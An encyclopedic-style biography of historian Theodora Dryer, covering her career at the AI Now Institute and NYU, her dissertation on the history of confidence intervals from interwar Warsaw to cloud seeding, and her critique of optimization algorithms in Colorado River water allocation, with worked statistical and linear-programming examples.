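# Theodora Dryer: historian of data, algorithms and water

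## Education and appointments

Theodora Dryer is an American historian of science and technology. She studies how governments, companies and armies came to rely on statistics and algorithms to manage farms, wars, weather and water, and she uses that history to criticise artificial intelligence's current role in climate policy. Her main historical subject is the confidence interval, a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. In its profile *Theodora Dryer*, the Social Science Research Council calls her a writer, historian and "critical policy analyst" whose work centres on the political functions of algorithms in water and natural resource management.

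In the 1920s, statisticians had to reach firm decisions about crops from patchy data, much as people who manage rivers or farms by software do now. Dryer's doctoral research follows the statisticians' methods from sugar beets into bombing, rainmaking and digital software. She connected this history to present-day AI in *AI and its Computing Landscapes*, the abstract of an invited talk for the American Physical Society's meeting of March 2020. She argued that AI systems depend on "computing landscapes", places where computing work changes the land and the political and cultural life on it. Developers collect data from these places, test algorithms there and then apply automated decisions to them. She named water policy, weather modification and farm technology as the areas to watch, and saw a growing gap between the people who have access to water data and those whom climate change puts most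 at risk. The abstract gives no figures for that gap, but it sets out a plan of work that her later career has largely followed.

### From physics to the history of data

The vita in Dryer's doctoral dissertation, *Designing Certainty* (2019), lists a B.A. from St. John's College in Santa Fe, New Mexico (2007), an M.A. in history and philosophy of science from the University of Leeds (2009), and a Ph.D. in History (Science Studies) from the University of California San Diego (2019).

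Dryer was first interested in physics. In *Your Artificial Future is Repulsive* (2024), an essay on climate and data technology, she recalled wanting to understand relativity theory at 19 and later writing two dissertations on the structure of space and time in quantum mechanics, presumably for her first two degrees. She stayed with the subject because of indeterminacy, the question of whether nature itself leaves some quantities without definite values. She later turned to history, and says she has spent her academic career on the historical links between data, anxiety and uncertainty.

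### The doctorate in San Diego

Dryer drove across the country from Boston to begin her doctorate in San Diego. Her vita doesn't list a starting date, but in 2019 she recalled the historian Robert Westman asking her "six years ago" whether she was writing a history of uncertainty, so she had arrived by about 2013.

The "Science Studies" in the degree's name refers to a field that treats scientific knowledge and technical tools as things people make, in particular places and for particular employers. Its students examine how a formula works, but also who commissioned it, who did the calculating, and how it affected people and land. This takes training in several disciplines. Dryer took courses or worked with the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kerry McKenzie, the sociologists Dan Navon and Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, and the communication scholars Kelly Gates and Morana Alač, among others,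 and she credits colleagues in ethnic studies and anthropology with changing how she did research. She credits her "foundation and training" in the field to another mentor, Naomi Oreskes, a historian known for her work on the denial of climate science. Dryer also taught for four years at Thurgood Marshall College, one of the university's undergraduate colleges.

Cathy Gere, a historian of science, chaired the dissertation committee. By Dryer's account Gere worked on the project at every stage, from the first loose ideas to the many rounds of editing. The other five members brought different specialities, and most of them are easy to recognise in the finished work:

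- Tal Golan, a historian of science, was among the project's earliest advocates and taught her the craft of historical research.
- Martha Lampland, a sociologist, shared her interest in how people live with numbers. Dryer cites Lampland's article on "false numbers" as a cornerstone for anyone writing the history of numerical methods.
- Charlie Thorpe, also a sociologist, pressed her on militarism and the philosophy of technology.
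- Mark Hendrickson, a historian, read and taught with her on labour, capitalism and economics, and she traces her idea of "data economies" to that work.
- Lilly Irani, who studies technology and labour, brought in the critical study of algorithms and the rights of technology workers.

The title page of Dryer's thesis, *Designing Certainty*, lists Gere as chair, and Dryer calls Gere "my advisor" in the acknowledgements. The History Dissertation DB lists Golan as the advisor, which is almost certainly wrong.

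### Fellowships and archives

Dryer's sources were spread across more than twenty archives and special collections, and she paid for the visits with grants. In 2015 she had research stipends from the Science Studies Program and the history department, and travel money from the University of California, Berkeley. In 2016 she had a fellowship at Berkeley's Bancroft Library, which mattered most for the research because the Bancroft holds the main collections she used. Her dissertation draws heavily on the papers of Jerzy Neyman, the Polish statistician who first designed the confidence interval and later taught at Berkeley. She also worked at University College London, the National Agricultural Library, the Smithsonian libraries and several branches of the US National Archives.

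She spent 2017–18 as a dissertation fellow of the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine in Philadelphia. Her project description on the consortium's page, CHSTM's *Theodora Dryer*, describes an earlier version of the thesis. The subtitle then included the phrase "algorithmic planning", the period covered ended in 1961, and she planned to follow two mathematical tools, a statistical test and a model for economic planning. By 2019 the subtitle had "computing" in place of "planning", the end date was 1970, and the thesis focused on the confidence interval.

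Three awards covered the final year, 2018–19. The American Philosophical Society gave her a residency at its library. The Charles Babbage Institute, an archive and research centre for the history of computing, awarded her its Tomash Fellowship. The IEEE, an engineers' association, awarded her its Life Member Fellowship in the history of electrical and computing technology. The last two awards are a fair sign that historians of computing accepted her broader definition of their field, since much of her material predates the electronic computer.

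### The AI Now Institute and New York University

Dryer went straight from the doctorate to the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Kate Crawford, then also a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then head of a research group at Google, founded it at New York University, which celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, described the plans in *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. The institute would study civil rights, biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labour and automation, with six NYU schools as partners. The list did not include water, and climate change came up only as something AI might help with, when Crawford named it among the technology's "extraordinary potential upsides".

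Dryer's appointment widened that agenda and brought a more sceptical view to it. She already knew the founders, and in her acknowledgements she thanks Crawford, Whittaker and their team for "seeing my vision" at a crucial moment in the project. CHSTM announced her first title, postdoctoral associate, together with her successful defence. By January 2022 she was Research Lead of Climate and Water, the title given in the contributor notes to *Water Justice and Technology* (2022), by Anson, Ballestero and colleagues. Dryer edited this collection on pandemic relief policy and water for the institute. The same notes describe her as studying how algorithmic decision systems pass on water injustice and environmental racism, and how technological development itself perpetuates the climate crisis.

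Dryer was probably a research assistant professor at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering in 2022, though the sources describe her post in three ways. The contributor notes of January 2022 state only that she teaches at Tandon. In September 2022 the podcast hosts Goldsmith and Dornan introduced her in *Water Justice & Technology Ep 2* as research assistant professor there. KUNM's *Water Justice & Technology Ep 2*, the page for the same episode at the University of New Mexico's radio station, calls her a "research professor" at NYU and names no school. The hosts' description is the most specific, and KUNM's looks like a loose shortening of it. American universities generally use "research" in such titles for posts outside the tenure track.

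After that, her profiles do not give a rank. The Social Science Research Council states that she "teaches on technology and environmental justice at New York University". Its profile is undated but mentions a group that launched in August 2023, so it was probably written then or later. The news site Truthout has nearly the same sentence on its undated author page, *Theodora Dryer*. Neither names a school within the university. In 2026 the engineering school's online staff list, NYU Tandon's *Tandon Directory*, has no entry for Dryer. The list includes adjuncts and visiting scholars, so she had probably left Tandon by then, though she may still teach elsewhere in the university.

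### The Studio and the Collective

Dryer has also built two small organisations. The Water Justice and Technology Studio, or Water Studio, publishes writing and art about data and technology in water management. KUNM's page for the 2022 episode lists her as its creative director, which suggests that the Studio existed by about then. The Social Science Research Council calls her its director. The Water Studio describes itself as "a space for policy, art, and calls to action", and says that it publishes "water stories and anticolonial policy" by artists, activists, scientists and environmental researchers.

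The Studio's interests are close to those of the 2022 collection, and Dryer kept working with at least one of its contributors, Amrah Salomón, a scholar of English and Indigenous border studies at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Salomón appeared with her on the podcast, and the two then wrote a follow-up, *Relief Remix* (Dryer and Salomón, 2023). In it they recall that the contributors first came together during the COVID-19 pandemic to confront relief programmes that, in their view, did harm in the name of help.

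There is little evidence of what Dryer was doing in 2025. The latest dated publication listed below is *Your Artificial Future is Repulsive*, from May 2024. The Water Studio has a donations page, but it is undated, so it doesn't show whether the Studio was still active in 2025.

Her other venture, the Critical Carbon Computing Collective, is a group of researchers, academics, activists and artists. The Social Science Research Council credits Dryer as its founder. The group published its launch statement in August 2023 in Branch, an online magazine about climate and technology. The statement listed eight names, with Dryer's first and Tamara Kneese's second. In 2019, Dryer had thanked Kneese as one of the scholars connected with a 2016 conference on algorithms at Berkeley.

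*Introducing Carbon Computing*, a launch statement by Dryer, Kneese and colleagues (2023), defines carbon computing as "the massive enterprise of using computers to manage the climate system". The term covers supercomputer simulations, machine learning and simpler tools such as accounting sheets. The group wants to know how computing adds to the unsustainable use of resources behind climate change, and what part it should play in an environmentally just future. Its members doubt that the carbon-counting tools offered by technology firms are accurate along whole supply chains, and they point out that a company can measure its emissions without cutting them. They also worry that a narrow focus on carbon hides other environmental and social harms. The statement includes no measurements of how large these problems are.

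Dryer and colleagues in the Collective speak well of technical work on emissions by Climate Change AI, a network of academic and industry-connected researchers, and the Green Web Foundation, which wants an internet free of fossil fuels by 2030. They present their own contribution as adding attention to labour, resources and history to such proposals. They acknowledge that most members work at large universities and some have ties to industry-funded nonprofits, and they do not claim to be independent of these institutions.

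Four short guides came out with the launch. Dryer co-wrote two, one on how states, companies and workers set the rules for climate technology, and another on the phrase "net zero", whose meaning depends on the calculation behind it. *Carbon Accounting and Computing*, by Pasek and Wiessner, covers the tools for counting emissions, and the fourth guide, by three other authors, covers labour organising.

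### Main publications

Dryer's vita lists two of the 2019 titles below as forthcoming. Her *Water Data at the Confluence* is listed here without a year because the Social Science Research Council's citation library dates it to 1970, which cannot be right because it studies a document from 1976.

- 2018: *Algorithms under the Reign of Probability*
- 2019: *Designing Certainty* (dissertation)
- 2019, forthcoming: *The New Critical History of Surveillance and Human Data*
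- 2019, forthcoming: *Seeds of Control*
- 2022: *Water Justice and Technology* (editor and contributor)
- 2023: *No AI for the Colorado River*
- 2023: *Relief Remix* (with Amrah Salomón)
- 2023: *Introducing Carbon Computing* (with seven others)
- 2023: *Policy and Tech* (with Anne Pasek and Andrew Meade McGee)
- 2023: *Computing Net Zero* (with Cindy Lin and Johannah Rodgers)
- 2024: *Your Artificial Future is Repulsive*
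- Undated: *Water Data at the Confluence*

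## The doctoral research: how confidence intervals entered computing

In *Designing Certainty*, Dryer argues that algorithmic computing is older than the digital computer. She dates its rise to the years between the world wars, when statisticians and officials were trying to make firm predictions from incomplete and unreliable information. She defines it broadly, as "a multinational and multidisciplinary reordering of the informational world" based on mathematical principles and limited by the machines available. By this definition, a clerk with a printed table and a hand-cranked calculator was already doing algorithmic computing. Electronic computers later took over the clerk's work.

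Dryer began the research in 2014 and wanted one piece of mathematics that she could follow from place to place. She considered several, including the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, and chose the confidence interval because it had appeared in all her earlier research. Dryer (2019) wrote in a review essay, *The New Critical History of Surveillance and Human Data*, that histories of data had "flourished" over the previous decade.

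### How a confidence interval works

Suppose an official wants to know the average harvest of the farms in a district but can visit only nine of them. The average of those nine is a fair guess, but another nine would have given a different one. A confidence interval puts a margin around the guess:

sample mean ± t × s / √n

Here *n* is the number of farms visited and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much their harvests differ. The multiplier *t* comes from a table and depends on the sample size and the confidence level, which the official chooses beforehand. If the nine farms average 50 sacks with a standard deviation of 6, then *t* is 2.306 for 95% confidence. The margin is 2.306 × 6 / 3, or about 4.6, so the interval runs from 45.4 to 54.6 sacks. The calculation assumes that the official picked the farms at random and that harvests in the district roughly follow a bell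 curve.

Dryer explains the formula through a classroom exercise from the 1970s, in which 12 students each drew nine values from the same large set. Her description in words mistakenly subtracts *t* × *s* from the mean and then divides the whole result by √9, when only *t* × *s* should be divided. With the farm figures, this would give an interval from 12.1 to 21.3, which does not include the sample's average of 50. The error does not affect the historical argument.

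Dryer quotes two statements about the 95% from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who warned that people often confuse them. The first is that the unknown quantity has a 95% probability of lying in the interval. The second is that the estimate comes from a method that is right at least 95% of the time. The theory supports only the second. The district's true average is a fixed number, and the range from 45.4 to 54.6 either contains it or doesn't. The chance lies in which farms are chosen. If many officials each visited nine farms at random, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true average, but no official would know whether theirs did. A statistician who wants a probability for one particular interval has to start with probabilities for the unknown average itself, which is the Bayesian approach.

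Dryer blurs the difference when she explains Hacking, because she describes the statistician as "95% confident" of being correct in both cases. Still, the confusion is close to the centre of her subject, because she is interested in how a cautious statement about a method becomes a firm statement about the world. She uses the term "(un)certainty work" for both turning data into probabilities and then making firm claims from them. "Confidence computing" is her name for the wider practice of turning error in data into probabilities so that people will trust and act on the result.

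### Small farms in Warsaw

Jerzy Neyman proposed confidence intervals in a lecture at the University of Warsaw in 1929. His student Wacław Pytkowski made the first numerical calculations while working on the "small-farm problem". Sugar beets feature heavily in Dryer's later chapters.

Poland had become independent in 1918, after about 150 years under foreign rule. Agriculture made up 62% of its economy in 1927, and farms of less than 20 hectares produced most of the crops. The new Department of Agricultural Economics wanted to know how profitable these farms were. It had limited data from 1927 and 1928, and the farms differed greatly between provinces. A typical question was what would happen to a farm's income if the farm spent another 100 złoty and nothing else changed.

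The usual tool was regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. Pytkowski did not trust a single regression over all the farms, so he first sorted them by size, spending and the capital they had invested in cows. This left him with small samples, for which he could use the *t* tables of William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery in Dublin. From these he worked out a range of possible values instead of a single one. He fixed the risk of error in advance, at 5% for example, and wrote that the limits of this range marked out the "risk of confusion". The group did such calculations by hand on graph paper, with mechanical calculators.

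Dryer has no transcript of Neyman's lecture and relies on a mention of it in Pytkowski's 1932 study. The Gestapo murdered most of the logicians and statisticians in the Warsaw circle and burned their libraries, and the London Blitz destroyed some of the papers Neyman had taken to England. Many of the surviving sources on the interval are retrospective accounts from the 1970s and 1980s, which Dryer admits made it hard to "read the story forward".

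Dryer has better evidence of how the group thought. Two of its statisticians, Józef Przyborowski and Henryk Wileński, worked at a seed-sorting station in Kraków that tested clover seed for dodder, a parasitic plant. The sorters took a sample from each sack and assumed it was random. But dodder seeds are heavier than clover seeds and sank to the bottom of the sack on Poland's broken roads, so a handful from the top made the seed look cleaner than it was. The two men drew up new tables that compared the top with the bottom. Karolina Iwaszkiewicz, another member, asked why one of two animals dies when both have apparently had the same dose of a toxin. She described what the experimenters could not know rather than proposing a cause. The unknowns included the number of virulent particles in a batch, the differences between mice, and whether the doses had been equal.

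Dryer treats confidence intervals as a philosophy as much as a technique. The Warsaw statisticians looked for the limits of their knowledge and stated them at the start of an experiment, whereas the English school, as she describes it, measured error afterward.

Her more ambitious claim is that the technical meaning of "confidence" also served to manage public anxiety. She understands anxiety as a preoccupation with the past that becomes a worry about the future, and she sees a similar pattern in statistical prediction, which uses old data to decide what to do next. She draws on interwar Poland, where inflation had wrecked the currency and foreign economists wrote constantly about the public's lack of "confidence" in it. Officials hoped that better farm statistics would help restore trust at home and attract foreign investors.

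The institutions that paid for the small-farm study did want to build trust, but it is much less clear that confidence intervals built any. Dryer's account of Warsaw doesn't show any peasant or banker being reassured by Pytkowski's limits. Neyman warned that figures from 1927 and 1928 could not settle the small-farm problem, because crop and soil prices had changed so much in the crisis after 1929. The link between the two kinds of confidence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that they share a word and a setting.

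### Telephones and sugar beets

In the United States, Dryer follows a related tool, the quality control chart. Walter Shewhart designed it at the Bell telephone company's engineering arm in 1924, with two human computers, Victoria Mial and Marion Carter, who collected thousands of observations and did the calculations. Bell made about 150,000 telephone transmitters a year, more than inspectors could test, and some tests destroyed the part. The chart let them work from samples. It tracked four measures, including the average and the standard deviation, and set limits for each. While the measures stayed within these limits, a manager could treat the variation as normal and leave the process alone.

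Edwards Deming, a mathematician at the US Department of Agriculture, thought that farming needed the same thing even more, because it takes a season or longer to find out whether a prediction about a crop was right. He brought Shewhart to lecture at the department's Graduate School in 1933 and Neyman in 1937. Neyman's lectures drew 221 people.

One of them dealt with sugar beets. Each year the Polish sugar industry compared varieties from several producers to find the sweetest. A committee bought seed on the open market and sent it to test stations under code numbers instead of the producers' names. In 4 of the 13 experiments that Neyman discussed, the organisers also used seed from the same bag as if it were different varieties. Any difference in sweetness between those plots had to come from the experiment itself, so it measured the experiment's error.

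American officials were not always so careful. In 1936 an administrator, John Mohler, told staff about a researcher who had asked how often he should repeat a beet experiment. A department statistician replied that seven positive results in a row left a "chance of error" of 1 in 128, and ten in a row 1 in 1,024. Those are the odds of getting such a run by tossing a coin, which differ from the odds that the researcher's conclusion is wrong. Confusing the two is much like the mistake that Hacking described.

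Dryer argues that in these years farming and manufacturing became parts of one statistical programme. Her archival sources show the same lecturers, charts and vocabulary moving between Bell and the department, and Deming wrote that statistical control was "the goal of all experimentation". They contain less evidence of what changed in the fields. Dryer notes that by 1937 almost three-quarters of the sugar-beet labourers in one Minnesota valley were Mexican American, but she attributes this to New Deal legislation, and control charts play no part in her explanation.

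This is the part of the thesis that most clearly reached print. Dryer published it as *Seeds of Control* (2023), a chapter in *Algorithmic Modernity*, edited by Morgan Ames and Massimo Mazzotti. Another catalogue record, *Seeds of control* (2022), dates the book a year earlier. The published subtitle refers to "control algorithms", which fits her view that a paper chart can be an algorithm.

### Rice and caste in India

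Statisticians at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata applied confidence intervals to people as well as crops. Dryer examines a 1936 study of the rice trade in Bolpur by Santipriya Bose. Bose measured hired labour in days of work per acre and could put limits on the error in its cost. The cultivators' contribution was harder to measure because they supplied the capital, worked the land themselves and carried the risk, and nobody had recorded the value of these contributions. Bose called the result an "undetermined margin of uncertainty", meaning that the error was too poorly documented to put an interval around it.

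Dryer reads such calculations as confirming the existing order of labour. That seems only partly right, because Bose also called the cultivator "the worst sufferer" in the trade and found that most of the profit went to middlemen. Both landlords and campaigners for the cultivators could have used the study.

Her case is stronger for the Bengal survey of 1945, which took body measurements from 3,250 people. The organisers sorted them by caste, religion and ethnic identity, then tested whether the groups' averages differed. The choice of groups was political, and it came before any calculation. A narrow interval around a caste's average measurement makes the caste look like a natural unit, though the same arithmetic would work for any other grouping.

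Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, the institute's head, insisted in 1950 that prediction is "never absolutely certain", and he linked statistics to an old Indian system of logic with seven kinds of "may be". Dryer contrasts him with the American Herbert Simon, who wanted statistical tests to give yes-or-no answers.

### Bombing tables

Dryer thinks the Second World War did the most to turn doubt into yes-or-no answers. After the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, a US committee wanted to know how to bomb a beach so that troops could cross it without setting off land mines. Neyman's group at his Berkeley laboratory worked on the problem using aerial photographs of where bombs had landed and records of when bombardiers had released them.

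To test its tables, the group needed a standard figure for how far bombs missed their targets. Trials at Eglin Field in Florida gave a figure of 400 feet in clear weather and without enemy fire. The field was on former national forest land that had belonged to the Muscogee and Choctaw until their forced removal in the 1830s.

An example from the group's 1944 report shows how the tables worked. A formation of bombers clears a path 500 feet wide, and the beach is 400 feet wide. To cover the whole beach, the formation can be off by at most 50 feet to either side. With a standard error of 400 feet, a formation is that accurate about one time in ten. Repeating the attack raises the chance of at least one clear path to 90% with 22 formations and 95% with 29. Dryer reports these numbers from the group's tables.

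Dryer calls them confidence intervals, but the calculation differs from Pytkowski's. He was estimating an unknown value from a sample, while the Berkeley group took the 400 feet as known and calculated the chance that a plan would succeed. Dryer partly recognizes this difference when she points out that "error" now meant feet on the ground as well as the risk of a wrong estimate. The link to Warsaw was Neyman himself and the habit of choosing an acceptable risk in advance, which is a looser connection than a single method moving from agriculture to bombing.

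Dryer calls the records of these raids "destruction data" and argues that military planning came to depend on producing more and more of them. Neyman did write that further trials proved nothing "unless they are made in very large numbers", but this shows only that the analysts wanted more data, not that commanders ordered raids to supply it.

Dryer's evidence on trust is better here than in Warsaw, because the audience left a record. The general in charge of Eglin was at first "rather skeptical" of the mathematics. In 1944 Derrick Lehmer, a Berkeley engineer, proposed a film projector that would replace the calculations with pictures of bomb patterns. Military reviewers objected that "a bomb fall is termed a pattern by courtesy only". Neyman had also warned, when discussing an earlier device, that a machine could not replace the computations. By Dryer's account, machines prevailed despite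 these objections, and work on automatic aiming continued through the Cold War.

### Cloud seeding and computer code

After the war, researchers applied the same statistical methods to weather control. In cloud seeding, aircraft or ground stations release particles such as silver iodide into clouds to make them drop rain or snow. Nobody can observe how much would have fallen anyway, so experimenters have to compare seeded and unseeded clouds and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

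Dryer studies a series of cloud-seeding experiments in the 1950s and 1960s over Indigenous land in the American Southwest, and she names Navajo and Hopi land among the places where people applied confidence intervals. Statisticians took their data from rain gauges, mapped each gauge as a point, and used the points to represent the whole region. The experiments are her clearest example of a computing landscape, a place that computing work changes. Unlike a count of farms, they could produce data only by trying to change the weather over other people's homes.

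In 1971 Neyman and Herbert Osborn published a paper on two Arizona experiments. In the title they claimed "evidence of widespread effect" without specifying whether rainfall had increased or decreased. By then computers were taking over such evaluations. Dryer ends with Algorithm 516, a procedure for obtaining confidence intervals that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, published in 1977. In the summary on the AI Now Institute's website, Dryer writes that by the 1960s programmers were designing digital algorithms to take over the (un)certainty work of human computers.

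Algorithm 516 is good evidence for that. It shows that programmers wrote code to calculate confidence intervals, but it is weaker evidence for Dryer's larger claims, such as that confidence intervals are in the "DNA" of digital computing and part of the material fabric of artificial intelligence. Computers can run without them, and to show that AI systems depend on them, Dryer would need to find them used in particular systems.

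### Method and politics

The people and techniques in Dryer's history are connected. Neyman appears in Warsaw, at the Department of Agriculture, at Eglin Field and in the Arizona studies, and Lehmer's projector used error charts that Mahalanobis had published in 1933. The political aims differed. The Warsaw group wanted to preserve peasant farming while making Poland easier for foreign investors to understand. Bell wanted cheaper inspection. Henry A. Wallace, Roosevelt's agriculture secretary, wanted to free his scientists from what he saw as corporate dogma, and one newspaper called him the "Farm Fuehrer" for this. Dryer acknowledges a "complicated blurring of socialist and capitalist ambitions" in the New Deal and says that mathematics did not determine this history.

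So the same tool could serve other ends, and in her own cases it did. But repeatedly, a ministry, a company or an army collected the data, chose the level of risk and acted on the answer, while the people on the land mostly provided the numbers. That is a serious criticism, but it applies more to those institutions than to the formula. A farmers' union could calculate the same interval from its members' harvests and use it to bargain over prices.

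In her 2024 essay on climate technology, Dryer described the history of algorithmic resource control as "an anxious program of trying to eviscerate uncertainty". The phrase suits the bombing tables but poorly describes the work at the seed-sorting station in Kraków, where two statisticians showed that a routine test was unreliable because the heavier seeds had sunk to the bottom of the sack.

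## Algorithms and water rights on the Colorado River

After her doctorate, Dryer's research moved from statistics and crops to optimization and water. An optimization algorithm finds the choice that scores highest on a stated goal within stated limits. In *Big Data Stream* (2021), an essay for the technology magazine Logic, she argued that on the Colorado River, which about 40 million people depend on, such algorithms had turned a century of colonial water policy into computer code. *Settler Computing* (2023), an article in the history journal Osiris, argued more precisely that water law and water algorithms shaped each other between 1950 and 1990.

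Both works rest on the idea of settler colonialism, colonial rule in which newcomers stay and take over land and resources from the people already there. Dryer uses "settler computing" to mean data-driven resource management that formalizes the taking of Indigenous resources. Her main case in the article is the Central Utah Project, enacted in 1956, which moves water from the Colorado basin in eastern Utah across the mountains to the cities and farms near the Great Salt Lake. She argues that while developers took water and land from the Ute Indian Tribe of the Uintah and Ouray Reservation for the project, modellers wrote this taking into linear optimization programs.

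### The rules for dividing a river

Under prior appropriation, the first person to take water from a stream and use it gets a lasting right to that amount. In a dry year the newest users lose their water first, and the oldest may lose none. The law requires a "beneficial use", a broad category that includes irrigation, towns, mining and industry.

Equitable apportionment is the fair division of a shared river among states. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave the upper and lower halves of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year each. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep, and is about 1,233 cubic metres.) A later compact gave Arizona 50,000 acre-feet of the upper half's water and divided the rest by percentages. Utah's share was 23%, or about 1.71 million acre-feet. But the river usually carried less than the 1922 compact had shared out. In *Application of Operations Research Techniques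 for Allocation of Water Resources in Utah*, the engineer Clyde (1971) used 1.438 million acre-feet to model the state's supply. Dryer calls this kind of law "quantitative", and it suited computers.

The Supreme Court added a different kind of right in Winters v. United States (1908). It ruled that when the government created the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana, it also reserved water for the people living there. Such a right dates from the reservation's creation, so it is often older than the settlers' rights, and a tribe keeps it even without using the water. The amount of water it covers is harder to settle. *The Second Treaty Era* (2024), an online history, points out that crops need different amounts of water, and that an open-ended right fitted awkwardly into a system based on prior appropriation. It also describes how federal projects meanwhile developed water at the expense of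 Native Americans, including the Utes in the Uinta Basin.

Dryer writes that settlers have since used the principle of beneficial use to push Native rights aside. She describes it as a rule that decides disputes in favour of whoever intends a beneficial use, but this is not quite the law. Beneficial use is a condition for holding an ordinary state water right, disputes are decided mainly by whose right is older, and Winters rights do not depend on use. Her account is more accurate about practice, because an irrigation district with federal money could build a canal and take the water, while a tribe with an older right but no canal had only a legal claim.

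### From punch cards to linear programs

Dryer begins the computing history with the US Geological Survey, which measured and mapped the basin's water, land and people from the late nineteenth century. Analysts at public universities, such as the University of Arizona, later put the resulting data on punch cards. The work expanded greatly in the 1960s, when economists and mathematicians used the cards in programs for distributing water.

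She traces the design of the programs to input-output economics. An input-output table records how much each industry needs from the others. Suppose a dollar's worth of electricity takes 30 cents of coal, and a dollar's worth of coal takes 10 cents of electricity. To supply households with $100 of electricity, power stations have to produce about $103 worth, because the mines use some of it, and the mines have to produce about $31 worth of coal. Once the planner has fixed what households get, the table determines how much each industry must produce.

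Linear programming adds a way to choose among possible activities. The planner lists what each activity uses up and what it earns or costs, and an algorithm finds the best mix. All the relationships have to be linear, so that twice the water brings twice the return.

Dryer says that the economist Wassily Leontief created input-output modelling in the 1920s to optimize the transport of grain in Soviet Russia. This looks wrong. Leontief left the Soviet Union in 1925 and published his first input-output table, which described the United States economy but did not optimize it, at Harvard in 1936. Dryer may have merged his work with Soviet research on transport by others, notably A. N. Tolstoi, who published a method for shortening freight journeys in 1930. But she is right to connect input-output modelling with optimization, since George Dantzig built on Leontief's model when he devised the simplex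 algorithm for the US Air Force in 1947.

Researchers prepared land for such a program by dividing it into blocks, which they called "problem settings", and treating each block as more or less uniform. Dryer writes that proposals for the Central Utah Project represented Utah as a square containing eight to ten smaller squares. A program then calculated how to distribute a given amount of water among the farm plots in each square to maximize profits and minimize costs for large agribusinesses and other industries. The squares did not show whose land they covered or who held rights to the water.

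### An illustration with two users

A small linear program, which is an illustration and not Dryer's own, shows how that omission works. An agribusiness and a Navajo cooperative share 300 acre-feet of water. The agribusiness earns $120 per acre-foot and can use up to 250. The cooperative earns $60 and can use up to 200. If *a* is the agribusiness's water and *c* the cooperative's, the program is:

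maximize 120*a* + 60*c*

subject to *a* + *c* ≤ 300, *a* ≤ 250, *c* ≤ 200, and neither below zero

Each acre-foot of water earns twice as much at the agribusiness, so the algorithm meets that demand first and gives the cooperative what is left. If the cooperative has a legal right to 150 acre-feet, the planner can add the constraint *c* ≥ 150 and run the program again.

| | Agribusiness | Cooperative | Total earnings |
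|---|---|---|---|
| No right in the program | 250 acre-feet | 50 acre-feet | $33,000 |
| Right to 150 acre-feet included | 150 acre-feet | 150 acre-feet | $27,000 |

The water right is missing from the first run, although nobody argued against it or overruled it. The answer is still correct for the problem the planner wrote down. This is the strongest argument for Dryer's view that a technical procedure can carry out a political decision without anyone having to defend it.

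One objection to Dryer is that the second run uses the same algorithm. If a planner can protect the right by adding one line, the fault lies in what people chose to include, and the remedy is to include more. But Dryer still has a point, because the program counts only earnings. The second run therefore shows the right as a $6,000 loss, with no credit for food that families grow and eat themselves or for having a say over the river.

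A lease could also recover the $6,000 loss. A cooperative with a secure right could lease 100 acre-feet to the agribusiness at, say, $90 per acre-foot. Total earnings would return to $33,000, and the cooperative would make $12,000 instead of the $3,000 it gets in the first run. This assumes that the law allows such a lease and that the cooperative wants one.

### What the Utah programs contained

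Several linear programs for Utah from the early 1970s survive in reports by researchers at Utah State University, and they support much of Dryer's description. Clyde's program had 338 variables and 204 constraints, and he solved it on an IBM computer with a form of the simplex algorithm. King, Andersen and colleagues printed the contents of the program's data cards in an appendix to *Development of Regional Supply Functions and a Least-Cost Model* (1972). The Geological Survey had supplied much of the basic data for the state's water planning.

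Clyde divided Utah into ten areas, most of them named after rivers and basins, such as Bear River and Uintah Basin. They seem to have followed the drainage of the land more closely than Dryer's grid of squares suggests, but the Ute reservation still had no area of its own.

He included the limits from the Colorado and other river compacts, which divide water among states, in the program's constraints, but left out individual water rights. He wrote that Utah's "planning studies have not been constrained by such rights", and that some questions about them would have to wait until the state carried out its plans.

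That omission affected white farmers' rights too, but probably not equally. Clyde described the state's planning as a way to protect existing uses while meeting new demands, and his basic model apparently held present diversions fixed, since he ran a separate version without that restriction. The figures would therefore include a farmer who was already taking water but leave out a tribe that had never had the means to use its right.

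The record on profit is mixed. Clyde's program minimized the cost of meeting an assumed set of demands. He admitted that net benefits would have been a better measure, but he lacked the resources to estimate the value of water. *Interregional Planning of Water Resources Allocations by Systems Analysis Approach* (Keith, Andersen and colleagues, 1973) instead used a "profit generating objective function", which maximized the net returns to water in farming once towns, industry and wetlands had what they required. The returns were for the whole state, and the researchers did not single out agribusiness.

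The results could also support arguments against the Central Utah Project. King and colleagues found that imported water was generally worth little or nothing if people upstream could use the water then evaporating from the Great Salt Lake. Keith and colleagues estimated the cost of building transfer facilities too early. Acting on these findings would have left more water in the Utes' basin, at least for a while.

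The dates fit poorly with the claim that law and algorithms shaped each other. Congress had approved the project 15 years before Clyde's report, and construction was already under way. Clyde was developing a method for planners and said that he had made little effort to define the costs precisely. These reports show that law shaped algorithms, since the compacts became constraints and unused rights were left out. They offer much less evidence that algorithms changed the law. The closest evidence is their practice of putting a price on legal limits. Clyde imposed legal, political and social limits on his model one after another to find the "imputed costs" of each, which made the cooperative's right look like a loss of $6,000.

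### The students' impact statement

Dryer's counter-example is a 1976 environmental impact statement on the Navajo Indian Irrigation Project. Since 1970, US law has required these statements, which set out the expected effects of major federal projects. Student members of the National Indian Youth Council, a Native American activist organisation founded in 1961, wrote this one in Albuquerque, New Mexico, for the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs. The project was to take water from the reservoir behind Navajo Dam, on a tributary of the Colorado, to irrigate land in northwestern New Mexico.

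The students supported irrigation in principle. John Redhouse, whom Dryer calls a founding member of the council, said on another occasion, "we're not anti-development, we're just anti-exploitation". The students objected to how New Mexico's government had decided to divert 330,000 acre-feet from the reservoir, with little explanation and too little Native oversight. They questioned the hydrological data behind the decision and corporate agriculture's influence on it. They also criticised recent changes in the Navajo Council, which they thought had made it harder for the Navajo to become independent of US resource management.

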